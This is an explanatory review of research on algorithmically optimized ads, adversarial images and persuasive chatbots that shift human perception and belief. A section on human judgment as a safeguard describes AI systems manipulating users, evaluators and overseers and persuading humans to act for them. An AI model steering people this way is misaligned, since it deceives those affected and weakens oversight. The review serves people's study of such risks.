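# Evidence that machine-optimized inputs can steer human perception and belief

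## What it means to optimize an input against a person

Algorithms can search for the picture, message, ranking or conversation that most changes what people see, choose, attend to or believe. An *optimized input* is one that an algorithm picks because it scores well on a measure of human response. *Steering* means moving a person's perception, choice, attention or belief toward a result chosen in advance. Evidence on how well steering works comes from computer vision, neuroscience, political science and advertising research, which have different practices and vocabularies.

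Advertising is the plainest example. A bookseller who writes a Facebook advert ("Spend your weekend with a new book!") is guessing what will work, and she will try a handful of versions at most and learn little from each. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta, Facebook's owner, trained a language model to write adverts that people would click on. Meta first took past adverts that had run with several texts but the same picture and audience, and trained a model to predict which text drew more clicks per view. The language model then wrote adverts, the predictor scored each one, and training adjusted the language model toward texts that scored well.

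In a ten-week trial with 34,849 US advertisers, those who received suggestions from this model had a click rate of about 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for those whose suggestions came from a model that only imitated well-made adverts. The gain was small, the statistical evidence for it was not overwhelming (p = 0.03), and the trial compared two language models rather than a model and a person. But Meta achieved the gain without anyone there having to know why the winning texts worked.

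### The general problem

One formula covers the bookshop advert and nearly everything else in this field:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in X} \; \mathbb{E}\big[s(R(x))\big]$$

Here x is an input, X is the set of inputs the algorithm may use, R(x) is the response of a person who receives x, and s turns that response into a numerical score. Responses vary from person to person, and from day to day in the same person, so the algorithm maximizes the expected score, where E denotes the average over people and occasions. The input with the highest expected score is x*.

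Most of the important decisions are in choosing X and s. In an attack on an image, X might contain every picture that differs only slightly from a given photograph. Meta used softer limits. Its training process subtracted points for long texts, because the model otherwise drifted toward writing too much, and for straying far from the model's original way of writing. For s, an advertiser ultimately wants purchases, but these are rare and so provide a noisy training signal. Jiang and colleagues therefore used clicks as a proxy. An algorithm that maximizes clicks will find texts that draw clicks, even if they don't lead to sales.

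The score can also depend on how the person changes. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) consider a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each user response. If the system maximizes the sum of rewards over many steps, it can gain by showing users what they already like, and also by changing them so that later rewards are easier to get. The number of steps matters a great deal, because no single recommendation can make anyone addicted but a long series might. This can happen even if the designer doesn't want addicted users. A system won't necessarily exploit every such incentive, since it may lack the data or the capacity to find the strategy.

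### Searching without access to the brain

The problem is best understood in computer vision. An image classifier is a mathematical function, and anyone who has the file can compute, for each pixel, whether raising or lowering its value makes a wrong label more likely. Shifting every pixel slightly in that direction gives an *adversarial perturbation*. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) recounts the standard illustration, in which changing pixels by less than 1/255 of the brightness range switches a classifier's label from "panda" to "gibbon". The *perturbation budget*, usually written ε, is the most the algorithm may change any pixel. A budget of 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale allows a change of up to 8 steps. In the formula above, X is the set of images within the budget and s is the probability, or its logarithm,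 of the label the attacker wants.

An adversarial example only has to cause a mistake, so its alterations can be visible. Elsayed and colleagues stress this because if adversarial examples had to be invisible or contradict human judgment, they could not fool a human by definition. They count a person as fooled when the person's answer differs from the correct label of the unaltered photograph.

The methods available to an attacker depend heavily on how much they know about the target. The US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box when they have little or none and may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. A person is a black box because nobody can compute a gradient through a brain. People are also hard to query, since each query takes up someone's time, returns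 a noisy answer and may change how that person answers the next one.

One way around this is to optimize against a *surrogate model*, which stands in for the person, and hope for *transfer*, where the result also works on the person. Transfer is plausible because images that fool one classifier often fool another with a different design or different training data, and an image built to fool five classifiers at once is more likely to fool a sixth. In their early tests on people, Elsayed and colleagues therefore optimized against ten networks together. In front of some of them, they placed a layer that blurs the picture toward its edges, roughly as the human eye does. The search still wastes computation wherever the surrogate responds to something the human eye ignores.

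A model trained on recorded human responses is a better stand-in for a person than the vision networks, which had learned only to label photographs. Meta's click predictor is a *reward model*, a model trained to predict how well an output will score, and it learned from how Facebook users responded to real adverts. But the record covers only what people have already tried, so the predictor is extrapolating when the language model writes something unlike any past advert. Jiang and colleagues point out that they did only one round of training, on old data, and that feeding the results of new adverts back into the process could let the system discover formats absent from the record.

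With live feedback, the system sends an input, observes the person's response and chooses the next input accordingly. A social media feed can work this way across millions of users, and a chatbot can do something similar within one conversation. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, single out this back-and-forth as a reason to treat conversational AI as a new kind of risk. The system can adjust its approach to each reply, influence can build over a long exchange in steps too small to notice, and no human reviews most of the conversations. Live feedback also removes the worry about transfer, because the person supplies the score directly. It requires a very large number of interactions, which big platforms have and most laboratories don't.

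### Four targets, and two ways of reaching them

Studies in this area target different outcomes. Some target *perception*, or what a person sees, such as whether a briefly flashed picture of a cat looks like a dog. Others target *choice*, the option a person picks in a game or a shop. Platforms mostly target *attention*, which they measure as *engagement* (clicks, replies, viewing time and return visits). Persuasion trials target *belief*, usually measured as agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100.

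Success with one target is weak evidence of success with the others. Someone who misreads a picture shown for a sixteenth of a second has not changed any beliefs. Beliefs can also change without a matching change in action, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) found at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a set of experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In the health experiments, a chatbot instructed to use manipulative tactics reversed the preference between two invented food supplements in more people than written cards did. However, it had no significant effect on whether people would give up bonus money for a trial of the supplement or ask to speak to an adviser.

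Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes *persuasion* as changing minds by giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject. *Manipulation* works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" more broadly, to include both "rational persuasion" and manipulation, so a measure of "persuasion" in work that uses their definition may include a good deal of manipulation.

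Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure. AI researchers often favor a version of the first, in which manipulation is hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective that the user cannot see. This definition fits a chatbot secretly instructed to recommend a sponsor's product, but it fits less well with guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure, which most people would call manipulation even though they are easy to notice.

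In practice, the two kinds of influence also occur together. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence on the benefits of exercise and shames the client about her body in the same session. Akbulut and colleagues therefore counted tactics separately from results. They listed eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency, and had a language model look for them in a chatbot's replies on public policy. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was instructed to use them, and in 8.8% when it had only a covert goal and an instruction not to deceive. The frequency of cues did not consistently predict how many people changed their views, so neither measure can replace the other.

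Optimized inputs pose an extra difficulty because the formula contains only the response. A click prompted by useful information and one prompted by a false alarm add the same amount to the score. Unless the designer writes the difference into X or s, the search will use whichever kind of input is easier to find.

### How hard the optimizer works

Two systems can have the same target and score but differ greatly in how much they search for an input. Prompting involves the least searching. Someone tells a language model to be persuasive, perhaps names a strategy, and takes the first answer. This process uses no measurements of human response, apart from whatever the model absorbed from its training text.

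Selecting the best of several candidates is a stronger form of optimization. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on 56,283 political conversations to predict how far a reply would shift a person's view. At each turn of a new conversation, a language model then drafted at least 12 replies (20 in a later experiment), and the person saw only the one with the highest prediction. If the persuasiveness of the drafts follows a bell curve and the reward model ranks them perfectly, the best of 12 will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations more persuasive than a typical draft, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Extra drafts therefore soon add little, and a reward model that makes mistakes will achieve smaller gains than these. Selection also helps less when the drafts are similar, which Hackenburg and colleagues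 suspect is why commercial models gained less from it than open ones did.

Training on human responses changes the model itself, which shifts all its drafts. This is a form of *post-training*, the further training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned to predict text. The milder version trains the model to imitate past successes, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with about 9,000 of their most persuasive dialogues. Reinforcement learning against a reward model, Meta's method, can go further because it rewards any text with a high predicted score, even if it doesn't resemble an earlier success. Repeating the cycle with fresh responses would increase the optimization pressure again. In image studies, the pressure depends on the size of the budget, the number of search steps and the quality of the surrogate.

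Stronger optimization doesn't always produce a larger effect. In the political conversations, selection made open models more persuasive, while imitation training made no detectable difference. The degree of optimization still matters when interpreting a result, because a weak effect from a prompted model is little evidence of what the same model could do after training on thousands of human reactions.

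### How studies report effects

Researchers report effects in several units, and the same result can look small in one and large in another. Suppose that 1,000 people talk to an AI that argues for a new railway, while another 1,000 talk to the same AI about cooking. The cooking group is an *active control*, meaning that it does something similar but neutral, so chatting with an AI cannot by itself explain a difference between the groups. Both groups start with an average agreement of 40 out of 100. Afterwards the railway group averages 50 and the cooking group 42. The effect is 8 *percentage points*, not 10, because the cooking group rose by 2 points without hearing any argument for the railway.

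If individual answers have a standard deviation (their typical spread around the average) of 25 points, the same effect is 8/25, or 0.32 standard deviations. This unit lets a reader compare studies that used different scales. Suppose half the railway group ends up above the midpoint of the scale, against 37% of the cooking group. The odds are 50 to 50, or 1, in the railway group and 37 to 63, or 0.59, in the cooking group. Dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of 1.7. People in the railway group are only about 35% more likely to end up above the midpoint, since 50% is about 35% more than 37%, so an odds ratio of 1.7 should not be read as "70% more likely".

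Relative figures need the same care. Meta's trial raised the click rate by 6.7% in relative terms, or one extra click for every 500 views. For belief, Simon illustrates a ten-point shift with someone who enters a bar mildly opposed to beer, talks to the barman, and leaves lukewarm about beer but still preferring wine. An average shift of ten points could also mean that everyone moved by ten, or that one person in five moved by fifty while the others didn't move.

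The comparison group matters as much as the unit. Hackenburg and colleagues mostly compared their chatbots with no persuasive conversation, while Akbulut and colleagues compared theirs with cards that already argued for one side. An odds ratio of 1 in the latter experiments would mean that the chatbot did no better than the cards, which may themselves have influenced many people.

### Human judgment as a safeguard

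AI safety researchers care about this because many plans for controlling AI depend on users to notice bad advice, evaluators to reject harmful outputs, and managers to decide when to switch a system off. A system that can steer these people weakens those checks without breaking any technical barrier. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a scenario in which an AI that cannot yet act in the world by itself first convinces humans to act for it. Ordinary training could also produce a system that steers people. When developers train a model on human approval, the person approving takes the place of R in the formula, and an answer that merely looks right can score as well as one that is right. Carroll and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently rule out systems learning to manipulate people without any designer intending it.

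The worry has become more pressing since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and professional canvassers in controlled conversations. Tadepalli sees no evidence of comparable persuasion outside studies. *Superhuman manipulation* would go beyond the study's result, since it requires a system clearly better at manipulation than the most skilled humans. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organization Forethought, defines persuasion broadly to include relationship-building, deception and capturing attention, and by that definition places current systems somewhere between the median person and the median professional. There is dispute over how much stronger optimization could improve them.

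## Images made to fool ordinary classifiers, tested on people

Images altered to fool ordinary classifiers also shift people's judgments in the same direction, but only slightly. These classifiers learned to label photographs and had no special training to resist attack. The size of the effect on people depends heavily on how long they look and which answers they can give. Until 2018, the usual view in computer vision was that adversarial perturbations don't affect people. Elsayed and colleagues pointed out that nobody had tested this thoroughly. They ran an experiment to test it, and several later experiments also used ordinary classifiers.

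### Altered photographs at a glance

Elsayed and colleagues used photographs from three pairs of categories: cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, and broccoli and cabbage. Their program altered each photograph toward the other category in its pair, in steps of 2 brightness levels up to a limit of 32. The researchers kept a picture only if it fooled all ten networks in the search.

The blurring layer in front of some networks was based on measurements of how sharpness falls off toward the edge of a macaque's vision, and on how far the viewer sat from the screen. A search for images that fool these networks gains nothing from fine detail near the edge of the picture, which a person looking at the center could not make out.

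The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns, and then pressed one of two buttons. People with plenty of time almost never mistake a cat for a dog, so a small effect would not show up in their answers. At 63 milliseconds they make mistakes even with unaltered photographs, and a perturbation could add a few more. The short exposure also limits feedback from later stages of the visual system to earlier ones. The networks had no such feedback, so limiting it should make human visual processing more like that of the networks.

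A change of 32 levels is visible, and any visible noise could make a picture harder to recognize. To control for this, the researchers also showed pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. These had almost the same amount and kind of noise, but it no longer lined up with the animal. On two networks that were not used to find the perturbations, the upright version succeeded on 57% to 89% of pictures and the flipped one on at most 1.5%.

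People also made more mistakes with the upright version. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the same experiment again and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in only 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for every pair of categories they worked on.

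Elsayed and colleagues also tested whether the perturbation pushed people toward a particular answer. They showed pictures for which neither button was correct, such as an airplane altered toward "dog" in a session about cats and dogs. For all three pairs of categories, people chose the targeted category more than half the time. This is better evidence of steering than the error rates, because noise that only degraded a picture of an airplane would not be expected to favor dogs over cats. The bias was clear when people answered quickly but not statistically significant when they answered slowly.

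With unlimited time, people generally named the altered pictures correctly. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback within the visual system may protect people who have time to use it. They also suggested that people may remain vulnerable however long they look, but to different perturbations, which searches against networks without feedback don't find. Later researchers got much larger effects using *robust models* (classifiers trained on adversarial examples so that small perturbations no longer fool them easily), which suggests that searches against ordinary networks miss many perturbations that would work on people.

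Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the 2018 cat and dog task with 50 people and no time limit. Participants made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial pictures, compared with 8.9% of the flipped controls. The researchers concede that perturbations this large may cover up the parts of a picture that distinguish a cat from a dog, which would also explain part of the 2018 result.

### Guessing the machine's label

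Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people can work out which label a machine gave to an image. Many of the images were patterns that an algorithm had built from scratch, rather than by altering photographs, so that AlexNet, an influential early image-recognition network, would label them as familiar objects. One was a round golden blob that AlexNet labeled a bagel.

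In the first experiment, online participants saw 48 such patterns and chose between AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other patterns. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Seven more experiments changed the answer choices, the question or the images. The new images included colored static, distorted handwritten digits and photographs with a small patch of noise in one corner. In each of these experiments, most participants did better than chance. When participants chose from all 48 labels and were asked simply what the image showed, 90% of them still picked the machine's label more often than chance.

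That 90% greatly overstates how much people agreed with the machine. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) pointed out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that it counts people rather than answers. With 48 images and 48 labels, a participant who matched the machine on two images counted as agreeing with it. By this method, about 45% of blindfolded participants would also count as agreeing. The average participant matched the machine on about 10% of images, compared with 2% for guessing, and none of the 335 participants matched it on half of them. A handful of images also accounted for much of the agreement, including one that AlexNet labeled "chainlink fence" and that does look like a chain-link fence.

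Dujmović and colleagues then replaced the random alternative labels with ones that also fit the image. One image contains a glowing orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". Against random alternatives, "volcano" is a sensible guess, because volcanoes glow orange and most objects don't. The new alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which could all involve an orange glow. Across ten images, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random alternatives and 28.5% with the competing ones, where guessing would give 25%. The test was deliberately hard, since the experimenters picked the competing labels by their own judgment. But the network gave its label a probability above 99% even with all 1,000 of its labels available.

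In another experiment, they selected 20 images on which at least nine out of ten networks agreed. People choosing between competing labels picked the networks' answer *less* often than chance. Fooling many networks therefore doesn't guarantee that an image comes any closer to fooling a person. This complicates the reasoning behind Elsayed's ten-network search, although that search, unlike this experiment, started from photographs.

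Zhou and Firestone suggested that the golden blob looks like a bagel in the way that a cloud can look like a dog, without anyone thinking that it is one. They also doubted that anyone could find the gibbon in the famous panda picture, because the perturbation is too small for many screens to display.

### Two nearly identical pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether perturbations that small, or nearly that small, affect people who can look for as long as they like. Such an effect is hard to detect because the main content of a photograph overwhelms everything else. Someone who sees an omelette will say "omelette", whatever faint pattern lies on top of it.

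They solved this by showing two altered copies of the same photograph side by side. Suppose one copy of the omelette photograph is perturbed toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". The participant has to say which looks more like a cat. The omelette is the same in both, so it can't favor either answer. If people are insensitive to the perturbations, they will choose each picture half the time.

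The perturbation budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels. Changes at the lower end of this range are very hard to see. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers compared face photographs with altered copies and had to say which was altered, or that the two were the same. They were right 35% of the time at 4 levels, about what guessing would give, and 61% of the time at 8 levels. That study used a different attack, so its figures are only a rough guide to what Veerabadran's participants could notice.

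The search ran against six networks. At each step the program randomly rotated, shrank or shifted the picture, so that the result would still work on different screens and from different angles. A blurring layer like Elsayed's made no reliable difference this time. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three main experiments. Each person judged 96 pairs, plus 8 with an obvious answer to catch anyone who wasn't paying attention.

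| The two pictures | How often people chose the one the networks favored (95% interval) | What might still explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| A cat photograph altered to be more cat-like to the networks, and the same photograph altered to be less so | 53–55% | Sharpening or blurring alone could make a cat more or less recognizable |
| A photograph of something else altered toward "cat", and the same photograph with that perturbation mirrored left to right | 55–57% | People might pick whichever picture looks more distorted |
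| A photograph of something else altered toward "cat", and the same photograph altered toward "truck" | 55–57% | The question is strange, and people may interpret it in different ways |

These are averages over all four budgets and several target categories, which also included dogs, birds, bottles, sheep and clocks. The bias grew with the budget in each experiment. At 2 levels, it was small but statistically reliable in all three experiments, and people comparing two different targets chose the predicted picture 52% of the time. If each budget had an equal share of the trials, the larger three must have averaged roughly 56% to 59% in that comparison. A network that had played no part in the search chose the predicted picture 85.3% of the time at 2 levels.

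The possible explanations in the table differ by experiment, so none accounts for all three results. The comparison of two targets is the most convincing because the researchers asked two questions about the same pair of pictures. People tended to choose one copy when asked which picture was more cat-like, and the other when asked which was more truck-like. Someone who always chose the sharper or noisier picture would give the same answer to both questions.

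Veerabadran and colleagues also checked several other explanations. In a separate experiment, people judged the unmirrored perturbations to be more distorting, but this did not account for their choices about cats. The bias did not come from a few unusual pictures, and the researchers found no evidence that it was stronger where the perturbation was more conspicuous. However, participants knew that their answers would be compared with a machine's, so some may have tried to guess what a machine would say, even though the instructions told them to use their own perceptual judgment.

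Elsayed and Mozer (2024) report in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* that participants typically felt their choices were arbitrary. The researchers connect this with older findings that people can use visual signals too weak to notice.

### Why people lean the same way as the networks

Veerabadran and colleagues think that people and networks are both sensitive to higher-order statistics of natural images, which are regularities beyond overall brightness or contrast, such as the way edges join into contours. Networks learn these regularities from millions of photographs, and people learn them over a lifetime of seeing. On this view, a perturbation toward "cat" adds faint traces of patterns that tend to occur in pictures of cats, and both people and networks respond to them, though to very different degrees.

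The alternative is that networks share people's weaknesses because their designers modeled them loosely on the visual cortex. To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small local filters and are partly inspired by biology, with self-attention networks, which relate every part of a picture to every other and come from language processing. In paired comparisons, people chose the predicted picture 51.5% of the time with the convolutional perturbations and 52.5% with the self-attention ones. Both figures were reliably above chance and did not differ significantly, so a brain-like design can't be the main reason for the effect.

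When people compared the two kinds of perturbation directly at 16 levels, they found the self-attention version more convincing. Its perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to prefer the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16. The explanation from image statistics is plausible and fits the results better than the alternative, but the evidence for it is indirect.

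### What a 55% choice rate means

Suppose that people choose the predicted picture 55% of the time, and consider 100 judgments. One way to get this figure is for the perturbation to settle 10 of the judgments and have no effect on the other 90. People then split those 90 evenly, 45 each way, which gives 10 + 45 = 55. In general, if a share $q$ of the judgments follows the perturbation and the rest are coin flips, the choice rate is

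$$q + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - q) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{q}{2}$$

At a choice rate of 55%, q is 10%. It is 4% at the 52% that Veerabadran and colleagues found for 2 levels, and about 71% at the network's 85.3%. The perturbation might instead influence every judgment slightly and decide almost none by itself. The average choice rate is consistent with both possibilities, but in either case the perturbation rarely changes a person's answer.

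Even a bias this weak can be established beyond reasonable doubt. A single participant who judges 96 pairs at a 55% rate will choose the predicted picture about 53 times, compared with 48 expected by chance. Random guessing would produce 53 or more predicted choices almost one time in five, so one person's answers are very weak evidence of a bias. With 389 participants, there are more than 37,000 answers, and a 55% rate means about 1,900 more predicted choices than expected by chance. If the answers were independent, that excess would be about 19 times the typical random variation.

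Veerabadran and colleagues warn that an effect too weak to matter for an individual could still be reliable across a population, and that software could produce it on a very large scale. This is true, but the experiment was designed to remove every other reason for choosing one picture over the other. Most choices outside the laboratory are less evenly balanced. If a shopper already prefers one of two products, the perturbation must overcome that preference, so the bias would probably be smaller than 5 points.

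### Brain scans

Researchers have also used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as an indirect measure of brain activity, to study how the brain responds to adversarial images. They measure how much the pattern of activity differs between each pair of pictures. They can then check whether these differences are similar across two sets of pictures, or between a brain and a neural network.

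Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, showed 14 people pictures of faces and objects for 300 milliseconds each. Some pictures were unaltered, some were perturbed toward "gibbon" by up to 48 levels, and some had random noise added. In several visual areas of the brain, responses to the adversarial pictures had a weak but significant similarity to a network's responses to the unaltered ones, while responses to the pictures with random noise did not. Han and colleagues conclude that early visual areas may treat adversarial noise differently from random noise without the person noticing.

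This result is shaky because the brain's responses to the unaltered pictures did not significantly resemble the network's either. If the method could detect processing that people and networks share, it should have done so most easily with those pictures.

During the scans, participants also judged whether each picture belonged to the same broad group (faces or objects) as the one before it. They were correct about 97% to 99% of the time, and the type of noise made no significant difference. But the test was insensitive, because half the pictures were human or animal faces, and a person who saw a hint of gibbon in a dog's face would still have classed it as a face.

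Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks*, gave people much longer to look at each picture, 2 seconds, but scanned only three people, one of whom was an author. The pictures were 40 photographs, altered copies that AlexNet mislabeled with over 99% confidence, and noise patterns that AlexNet placed in the original categories with similar confidence. In all five visual areas examined, activity for the altered copies resembled activity for the originals far more than activity for the noise patterns did. The brain's responses thus matched what people see in the altered copies, an ordinary photograph with a little noise on it. A bias of a few percentage points would have a much weaker effect on brain activity, which a study of three people could easily miss.

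### From a shared sensitivity to control over what people see

To covertly control what someone sees, an attacker would need to alter a picture without the person noticing and make them see something it doesn't contain. None of these experiments did both at once. Elsayed's perturbations changed which animal people reported, but they were visible and worked mainly when people saw the image very briefly. Veerabadran's smallest perturbations were probably invisible, but people who saw a single altered picture and had to name its contents made few mistakes even at 16 levels. The bias appeared only when the experimenter supplied the word "cat" and required an answer.

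Elsayed and colleagues raised the possibility that a politician's photograph could be altered before an election to make the person look less trustworthy. Veerabadran and colleagues share this concern, but their results suggest only that such a photograph might look slightly more like a cat or a dog. They leave open whether a perturbation could shift an impression such as trustworthiness.

People and networks can share this bias without sorting pictures in the same way. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, point out that perturbations can transfer between two systems that correspond only in part. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the pictures made to produce disagreement between it and another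 model, each classifier matched people's choices about half the time, no better than guessing. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85% to 87% of the time.

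## Images made with more human-like vision models, and stimuli that drive brain activity

Robust models approximate human vision much better than ordinary networks do, although they often classify ambiguous pictures differently from people. Images optimized against ordinary networks shift people's answers by a few percentage points, while images optimized against robust models have led most people to report a different animal from the one in the original photograph. Researchers can also use similar models to find pictures that make chosen neurons in a monkey's brain fire unusually fast. How much control these methods give over people depends on how visible the changes to the images are, and on whether a change in neural activity alters what someone sees or thinks.

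### How adversarial training works

In ordinary training, a program shows a network a labeled photograph, measures the network's error and adjusts its weights (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce that error. Adversarial training adds a step before each adjustment. The program first searches for the small perturbation that makes the error as large as possible, and then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the *perturbed* photograph correctly. In symbols, it looks for

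$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

where x is a photograph, y its correct label, f the network with weights θ, L the error, δ the perturbation and ε the budget. Each adjustment changes which perturbations work, so the program has to search again every time. This is expensive. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used 7 to 10 search steps for each photograph, and training took about eight days on four high-end graphics processors.

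Adversarial training is usually thought to bring a network closer to human vision by changing which features the network relies on. An ordinary network may recognize dogs partly from faint patterns that happen to occur in photographs of dogs and that people ignore. An attacker can erase or fake these patterns with a small change to the image, so a network that relies on them does badly in adversarial training. Over many rounds, training favors features that are too large to erase with a small change, such as the shape of an ear. People use those features too, so a perturbation that changes the robust network's answer has to alter something a person can also see.

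Recordings from a monkey's brain fit this explanation. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) studied 21 recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), the last stage of the brain pathway that recognizes objects. The researchers searched for perturbations that most changed the response of each site, and of individual units in artificial networks. Relative to their normal variation, units in an ordinary network were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, while units in robust networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The gap between the sites and the robust units may be larger than measured, because the researchers had full access to the networks but only an approximate model of the monkey's brain.

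The approximate model was itself built on a robust network, and the perturbations found with it changed the activity of the monkey's neurons far more than random noise of the same size did. That made it reasonable to expect an effect on people, even though two systems can be similarly sensitive but to different things.

### Changing which animal people report

Gaziv and colleagues recruited 119 people online. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen and then nine buttons labeled dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect, with no time limit for answering. The pictures came from searches against four networks with the same design, one trained ordinarily and three trained adversarially with budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The searches used no data from people.

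In one experiment, the search only had to push the picture away from its correct label. People no longer named the original animal in about 90% of their reports when the pictures were made at a budget of 30 with the network trained at 3. Pictures made with the ordinary network at the same budget had almost no effect.

In the other, the search aimed at a specified animal, and people chose that animal about 60% of the time. Random guessing would give 11%, but that comparison understates the effect, because someone who plainly sees a dog will hardly ever press "crab". Perturbations from the ordinary network had no effect, and neither did mixing in part of a real photograph of the target animal within the same budget. Since the starting photographs and budgets were the same throughout, the difference must come from the network that guided the search.

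The effect was much the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, whereas Elsayed's perturbations worked mainly on people who saw the picture very briefly. The effect also held, at 55%, for arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media.

Networks adversarially trained at budgets of 3 and 10 were both useful guides to human vision, though the one trained at 10 needed slightly larger changes. The network trained at a budget of 1 was a poor guide. Causing the same rate of errors in people took about twice the budget needed for a second robust network not used in the search, so even with this surrogate, a good part of the budget goes to changes that affect people less.

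### How visible the changes are

Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations small, and the budget of 30 does not mean 30 brightness levels. It limits the total length of the perturbation, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. Each picture has 224 × 224 pixels with three color values each, or 150,528 values, and each value runs from 0 to 1. The root-mean-square change, a kind of average that gives more weight to large changes, is therefore

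$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx \frac{30}{388} \approx 0.077$$

On the usual scale of 0 to 255, this is about 20 levels.

An average change of 20 levels across a whole picture is visible, whereas Veerabadran's largest perturbations changed no value by more than 16. Guo and colleagues describe a budget of 1 as barely noticeable, and the budget here is 30. The algorithm can also distribute the change unevenly. If it altered only a tenth of the values, it could change each of them by about 62 levels, which is enough to draw an eye or the edge of a wing.

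By other standards, a perturbation of 30 is small. Two unrelated photographs from the same collection are typically about 130 apart, so it is less than a quarter of that distance. Random changes of up to 30 don't stop people from recognizing the animal.

The best clue to whether people were fooled or saw a different picture comes from a variant in which the search started from pure noise. People named the prescribed animal 70% of the time. Noise contains no animal, so the algorithm must have drawn one within the budget of 30. Someone who sees such a drawing on top of a faded dog and answers "frog" is mostly reporting what is there. The nine buttons also gave people no way to answer that the picture looked altered or seemed to contain two animals.

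This makes the result less alarming than the 90% figure suggests. It supports the idea that a robust model can identify which changes affect what people see, but it isn't evidence that invisible edits can control what they see. The algorithm made a picture of one animal look like another with a fraction of the difference between two ordinary photographs, and without instructions about what a frog looks like to a person. Hiding the edits also matters less outside the laboratory, where viewers rarely have the original for comparison, though they may still notice that a picture looks odd.

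Gaziv and colleagues treat their numbers as lower bounds, because a more human-like model would presumably yield more efficient changes. They don't know whether every photograph has a nearby version that people would see as something else, or how much this varies from person to person.

### Faces that divide observers

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, studied how people differ in reading facial expressions. They generated faces that a classifier found ambiguous between two emotions, such as anger and fear. To keep the search on features that people notice, they used an image generator that had learned what photographs look like, rather than a robust model. They steered each face toward the point where the classifier favored both emotions and discarded faces that missed it.

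The final analysis included 66 online participants, who saw each face for 200 milliseconds and chose among six emotions. For nearly 80% of the 1,678 faces, more than 60% of answers were one of the two intended emotions, compared with 33% expected from guessing.

That figure combines two very different results. Both a face that everyone calls angry and one that splits people between anger and fear meet the criterion, and an ordinary picture of an angry person would have met it too. Each face received only about 13 answers, a small number for estimating how people's judgments divide.

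Deng and colleagues then trained classifiers on the participants' answers. A classifier adjusted to one person's answers predicted that person's later choices about 3% more accurately than one trained on the whole group. In principle, an attacker could use such a personal model as the surrogate, but the small gain suggests that, at least for facial expressions, a general model already captures most of what can be predicted.

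The faces were entirely new, so the study does not show that someone could covertly change the expression in an existing photograph. But it does test optimized images on a task closer to social judgment than telling cats from dogs.

### Images edited to teach

Optimization can also push an image toward its correct label. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) altered photographs of animals to make a robust model more confident of the right answer. When 62 people saw each picture for 17 milliseconds, they correctly named the animal in 75% of unaltered photographs and 84% of those altered at a budget of 20. Three standard tools for improving contrast and lighting changed the pictures more but had no significant effect.

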